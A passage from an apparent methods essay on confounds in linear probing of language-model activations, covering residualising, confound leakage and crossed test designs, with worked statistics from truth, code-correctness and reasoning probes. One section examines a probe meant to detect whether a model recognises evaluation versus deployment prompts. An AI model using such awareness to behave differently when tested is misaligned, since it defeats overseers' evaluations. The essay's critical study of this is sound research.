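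The label can also affect the text, as when the correct answers in TruthfulQA deny a misconception. The negation is then part of what makes the answer true, so removing all trace of it from the activations would remove real signal. A better approach is to keep the items, report the nuisance-only score, and test the probe on true affirmative statements and false denials.

A third factor may drive both the nuisance and the label. Suppose the items are questions, the label is whether a model answers correctly, and the nuisance is whether the prompt is short. Easy questions tend to have short prompts and correct answers. If prompt length and correctness each match difficulty 92% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, they match each other 85% of the time. Difficulty is usable signal if the goal is only to predict failures, but it is a confound for the claim that the model represents whether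 its own answer is right. Controlling for length removes only part of this confound. A probe that detected only difficulty would be right 92% of the time and would add 0.20 bits to what length provides, so even conditional probing on length would wrongly suggest that the probe had detected something beyond difficulty. The remedy is to condition on difficulty itself, for instance by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, as Kirin did.

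Finally, a filter can create an association that wasn't in the original data. A pool of 2,000 answers might contain 500 for each combination of true or false and long or short, so that length carries no information about truth. A judge model then discards answers it rates as unclear. It keeps 85% of the long true and short false answers but only 15% of the rest, which produces the table above. Here too, controlling for length removes an artefact. If the builder saved the discarded answers, the researcher can use the full pool. Otherwise, weighting each answer by the inverse of its chance of passing the filter restores the balance, if the filter depended only on length and truth. If confident wording also raised an answer's chance of passing, the short true answers that remain will be worded with unusual confidence, and these weights won't correct for that.

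Filters are easy to overlook. When Sahoo and colleagues measured how the activations for different kinds of reasoning cluster, they used only problems the model had solved. The model solved 73.2% of the deductive problems, 93.6% of the inductive ones and 91.2% of the abductive ones, so the filter dropped more than a quarter of the deductive problems, presumably the hardest ones, and less than a tenth of each of the other two kinds.

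| Cause | Controlling for the nuisance removes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The builder tied label to source | an artefact | rebuild, or else match or reweight |
| The label shapes the text | real signal | report the score and test on items that break the link |
| A third factor drives both | part of the third factor's effect | condition on the third factor |
| A filter selected items jointly | an artefact | return to the pool, or reweight by the chance of selection |

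### Changing the nuisance by hand

Editing a few items can show whether the nuisance is part of the property. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express this idea as two probabilities:

necessity = P(changing the feature changes the label | the item has the feature and the label)
sufficiency = P(adding the feature produces the label | the item has neither)

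The director's name in a film review has low necessity, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether the review is positive. In textual entailment, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, "not" has high necessity, because removing it often removes a contradiction. A good model should ignore the name, but it has to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

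One can estimate necessity by removing the feature, having a language model fill the gap, and asking a person to label the result. Often the answer is clear without an experiment. Changing a statement's source, padding a prompt or lengthening an answer would not change the label, whereas deleting a negation usually would. Edits therefore distinguish the negation example from the other three, but telling those three apart requires information about how the dataset was built, such as difficulty ratings or the discarded items. Several causes can also act at once. Joshi and colleagues point out that negation affects entailment directly, but that crowdworkers also tend to negate the first sentence when asked to write a contradiction.

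Sufficiency is less helpful for truth labels. Adding "not" reverses the truth of a simple statement, so by this definition "not" is almost perfectly sufficient for both truth and falsehood. Yet a probe that detected only "not" could do no better than chance.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of controlling for features with low and high necessity. Using MultiNLI, they compared two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence, which are irrelevant to entailment, with the share of words that the two sentences have in common, which is relevant. After fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature did not predict the label, they repeatedly deleted the directions that a linear classifier could use to detect it. Doing this for the exclamation marks barely affected accuracy on the entailment task, but doing it for word overlap caused a large drop at around 300 rounds, when most traces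 of overlap had gone. That many deletions might do some damage whatever the feature, so the comparison with the exclamation marks is essential.

Balancing the labels also had different effects for overlap and exclamation marks. A model trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. There was no such gap for exclamation marks. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap pairs require knowledge of word meanings, such as that "whole" means "entire", while low-overlap pairs require knowledge of the world. Similarly, a truth probe trained on equal numbers of true and false denials might still fail on affirmative statements.

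### Residualising

Residualising controls for a nuisance without discarding items. For each activation dimension j, the researcher fits a regression

a_j = α_j + β_j · n + r_j

where n holds an item's nuisance values and r_j is the part of the activation that they do not predict. The probe is then a classifier on the residuals r instead of the activations a.

The regression should be fit only on the training folds. Fitting it on the full dataset nearly balances the residuals between the classes when the nuisance is closely tied to the label. This can push scores below chance, as balanced columns do. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports below-chance accuracy from confound regression on brain scans, and the bias disappeared when the regression was fit within each fold. The paper concludes that this was the only appropriate method it tested.

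Refitting in every fold does not help when source and label coincide, as in the reasoning-mode study of Sahoo and colleagues. There, subtracting each source's average activation gave all three classes the same average in every dimension. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the weights for one class is

Σ (p − y) r

where p is the predicted probability of that class and y is 1 for its members. If p starts at one third for every problem and the average residual of each class is zero, this sum is zero. The probe has nothing to learn from, whatever the activations contained.

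Suppose one dimension recorded the kind of reasoning perfectly, with the values 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting each source's average would turn all of them into 0, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 33.3%. A network that represented only the source would produce the same result. In terms of information, with S for the source,

I(Y;A|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|A,S) = 0 − 0 = 0

because the source already determines the label. The reported fall to about 33.5% therefore follows from the design, whatever the model represents. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly, so the class averages are almost equal rather than exactly equal.)

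They acknowledge that including source in the regression could remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only option count and response length. That would still not show whether the probe detects the kind of reasoning. Option count identifies the abductive problems, so removing it also removes the average difference between them and the rest. The deductive and inductive problems have the same option count, and the probe separated them almost perfectly, but they come from benchmarks with different vocabulary and subjects, so the probe may be detecting those differences instead. They also suggest comparing kinds of reasoning within a single benchmark, which is a better test.

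Two of their other results do not depend on residualising. They matched each of the model's written solutions to the closest of three descriptions of reasoning, and 42.5% matched the intended kind. If they classified all 750 solutions, this is more than five standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, though Sahoo and colleagues treat it as barely above chance. They also tried changing the model's reasoning by adding the difference between two class averages to its activations. This corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

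### Prompt length and code correctness

Residualising is more informative when the nuisance and the label overlap only partly. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. A linear probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass the task's tests. The model's code passed on 40.1% of the tasks.

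| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.881 |
| Activations, residualised on prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Here, unlike in the reasoning-mode study, the probe could have fallen to chance or kept its full score, and it kept most of its score. The reported margins of about 0.01 are too narrow because they come from 50 random splits of the same tasks. A standard approximation for 178 passes and 266 failures gives a margin of about 0.035 for the raw score. Even with that wider margin, the residualised probe scores far higher than prompt length.

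The regression removes only the linear effect of length. Suppose one dimension encodes the logarithm of prompt length, with values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for prompts of 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens. The best straight line predicts 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, which leaves residuals of −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. These residuals are uncorrelated with length, but each one corresponds to exactly one length. They are highest for the two medium lengths, so a linear probe could use them if the model did best on prompts of medium length.

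Di Cicco's other baselines suggest that this matters little here. Using prompt length alone, boosted trees got an AUC of 0.649 and a random forest 0.642, no better than logistic regression. These results show no sign of a curved relationship between length and correctness that could make the leftover traces predictive, and even flexible models of length score well below 0.842.

Difficulty is a more serious problem, because the tasks range from easy to hard and Di Cicco did not control for this. If the model solved 80% of the easy tasks, 33% of the medium ones and 7% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each, its overall pass rate would be 40% and the difficulty level alone would have an AUC of 0.84. These rates are invented, but they show that a probe that detected only difficulty could match the residualised score. Di Cicco could test this by computing the probe's AUC separately for easy,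 medium and hard tasks. A high AUC within each level would be better evidence that the activations contain information specific to the model's solution, although tasks of the same level still differ in difficulty.

### When residualising adds information

Residualising can also put nuisance information into the features if the classifier is non-linear. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage* with the strongest possible confound, the label itself. On data about bank customers, they regressed the label out of every feature and trained a two-level decision tree. Its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 when it should have fallen, even though the features had hardly changed (the median correlation with the originals was 0.99).

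For example, suppose a column of zeros and ones averages 0.3 for positive items and 0.4 for negative ones. After subtracting each class's average, every positive item has a value of −0.3 or 0.7, and every negative item −0.4 or 0.6. The two classes now have the same average, so a linear classifier cannot separate them. But no value occurs in both classes, so a tree with two levels can separate them perfectly.

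To check for leakage, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature across items, which destroys its relationship with the label, then residualised and trained the tree again. The shuffled features gave an AUC of 0.48 without residualising and 0.99 with it, and the 0.99 can only be leakage. This check can miss some leaks. In a simulated example, the leak depended on how a feature was distributed within each group of the confound, and an ordinary shuffle didn't reveal it but shuffling within the groups did.

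The problem was common in their tests. Regressing out the label improved random forests on seven of ten public datasets and small neural networks on seven. With weaker simulated confounds, random forests improved on five. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a milder case, in which predictions of cognitive test scores improved slightly after sex, age and education were removed. The paper infers that information about these variables leaked into the predictions. An improvement alone does not prove this, because removing a nuisance can also uncover signal it had masked. Linear probes are largely safe from this leakage, but anyone who trains boosted trees or a neural network on residualised activations should run the shuffling check.

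### Which of two cues a probe follows

Crossing the nuisance with the property shows directly which one a probe's predictions follow. For truth and length, this requires four sets of statements: short and true, short and false, long and true, and long and false.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| True | training | test |
| False | test | training |

In the two training sets, truth and length both predict the label perfectly. The test sets reverse the relationship between them, so a probe that relies on truth will classify the short true statements as true and the long false ones as false, while a probe that relies on length will do the opposite.

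A simple model shows what decides the outcome. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let l be +1 for long statements and −1 for short ones. Suppose the average activation in each cell is

**a** = **m** + t**u** + l**v**

where **u** and **v** are the shifts due to truth and length. The averages of the two training sets differ by 2(**u** + **v**), so a probe that uses this difference as its weights, like Marks and Tegmark's simpler probe, points along **u** + **v**. Its score for a typical short true statement, measured from the midpoint **m**, is proportional to

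(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|²

Whichever property shifts the activations more determines the probe's prediction. If |**u**| is 1 and |**v**| is 2, the score is −3 and the probe classifies the statement as false. If the sizes are reversed, the score is +3. Nuisance-only accuracy in training is 100% in both cases.

The same model applies to the dataset at the start of this section, where the nuisance matches the label 85% of the time. The average of l is 0.7 for true statements and −0.7 for false ones, so the probe points along **u** + 0.7**v**. If **u** and **v** are at right angles, with sizes 1 and 2, a short true statement scores 1 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.8, so the probe still follows length and is right on 85% of the items. But if there is little noise, logistic regression can use the 150 exceptions to find a direction that ignores length and classifies almost every item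 correctly. One probe can therefore rely entirely on length while another, trained on the same activations and labels, ignores it.

### Evaluation or benchmark layout

Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness applies this design to real prompts, with evaluation or deployment as the property and benchmark layout as the nuisance. The two cells in the original training data were 1,076 benchmark questions and the same number of user chats, matched in length within 30 bins. The test cells were chats rewritten in benchmark layout and the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations. The table gives the share of prompts that a probe at layer 24 classified as evaluation.

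| Prompts | Intended class | Trained on two cells | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual openings | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chats | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chats in benchmark layout | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on two cells followed layout in both test cells. The MuTual result is weak evidence for this, because the first line of a dialogue, without its question, contains little to mark it as a test. The rewritten chats are stronger evidence, though Devbunova rewrote only chats that fitted the benchmark templates, such as knowledge and maths questions, so the probe might have responded to exam-like content instead of layout. That explanation is unlikely because the probe's rate was near zero on the academic-tone rewrites, which had the same content.

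The result depended on details of the rewriting. In some of the early multiple-choice rewrites, the rewriting model had filled in an answer, and the probe classed only 55% to 70% of them as evaluation. After Devbunova removed these answers, the figure rose to between 94% and 95%. A crossed test can therefore misstate how much a probe relies on a nuisance if the edit also changes something else.

Training on all four cells made the probe rely much less on layout, but it doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the probe learned the underlying concept. The cells contain different kinds of text, namely benchmark questions, dialogue openings, chats, and rewrites by another language model. The test prompts came from the same four kinds as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to associate each kind with its label. Only two of the cells had matched lengths, and the dialogue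 openings were shorter than the rest. The same probe classed none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although those prompts exist to test models. Showing that the probe detects evaluation would require conversational test prompts from a new source.

### Truth probes with the surface cues reversed

Namjoo and colleagues trained truth classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on answers whose surface cues suggested the wrong label. Each classifier was a logistic regression fitted to representations from one of nine frozen pretrained models. Each test set had 131 questions with one true and one false answer, and a classifier was right if it scored the true answer higher, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

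In the inverted set, the true answer is a short, plain assertion, while the false one is longer, opens with a negation and contains a hedge such as "usually". In the natural set, a language model wrote the answers with instructions to ignore such features. Namjoo and colleagues trained each classifier on the full dataset and on the 476 pairs that Audit-Prune had kept. Because a smaller training set can lower accuracy on its own, they also trained the classifiers on random sets of 476 pairs.

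| Representations | Inverted, full | Inverted, random 476 | Inverted, cleaned | Natural, full | Natural, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.450 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.618 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.332 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.588 | 0.492 | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
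| Six surface features only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 | 0.679 |

After training on the full dataset, the Llama classifier chose the true answer for 35 of the 131 inverted questions, compared with 83 of the natural ones. Cleaning the training data raised the inverted score to 59. The Qwen2.5-1.5B classifier got 77 inverted questions right after full training and 75 after cleaning. Its score didn't improve partly because the cleaned set is smaller. Random training sets of the same size had a mean accuracy of 0.492 (standard deviation 0.069), compared with 0.57 for the cleaned set, so cleaning may have helped by about 0.08.

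The classifier that used only the six surface features got every inverted question wrong, even after training on the cleaned pairs, in which those features barely predict the label. This is possible because accuracy on pairs depends only on which answer scores higher, so a classifier with tiny weights on negation and length still gives a higher score to the answer with more of both. The inverted questions also exaggerate these differences. Their false answers are 4 to 10 words longer than the true ones, whereas correct answers in TruthfulQA are on average less than one word longer than incorrect ones. The test is good for detecting whether a classifier uses a cue, but it overstates how much the cue would matter on ordinary text.

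The inverted answers may also be harder to understand. Namjoo and colleagues gave the model that wrote them examples such as "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without consequence to your joints." A classifier could score this as true because it associates negation with truth, or because its representations do not capture that the negations cancel out. An automated check flagged 40 of 111 false answers because they might no longer state the same misconception as a plainer version. Namjoo and colleagues kept these after verifying that the labels were correct.

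Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. It got 93.6% right on pairs from MultiNLI's own development set, but only 56.2% on a set built to expose reliance on overlap, which also contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. A low score on this kind of test can therefore come partly from unfamiliar constructions. For the truth classifiers, the improvement after cleaning is better evidence of reliance on the cues than the low scores are, because the test sentences stayed the same.

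Classifiers with the same nuisance-only score can rely on the nuisance heavily or almost not at all. All the classifiers trained on the full dataset saw the same 790 pairs, so the nuisance-only AUC of 0.715 applies to all of them. The Llama and BGE-Multi-Gemma2 classifiers also scored almost the same on natural answers (0.634 and 0.641), but reversing the cues lowered the Llama classifier's accuracy by 0.367 and the BGE-Multi-Gemma2 classifier's by only 0.007.
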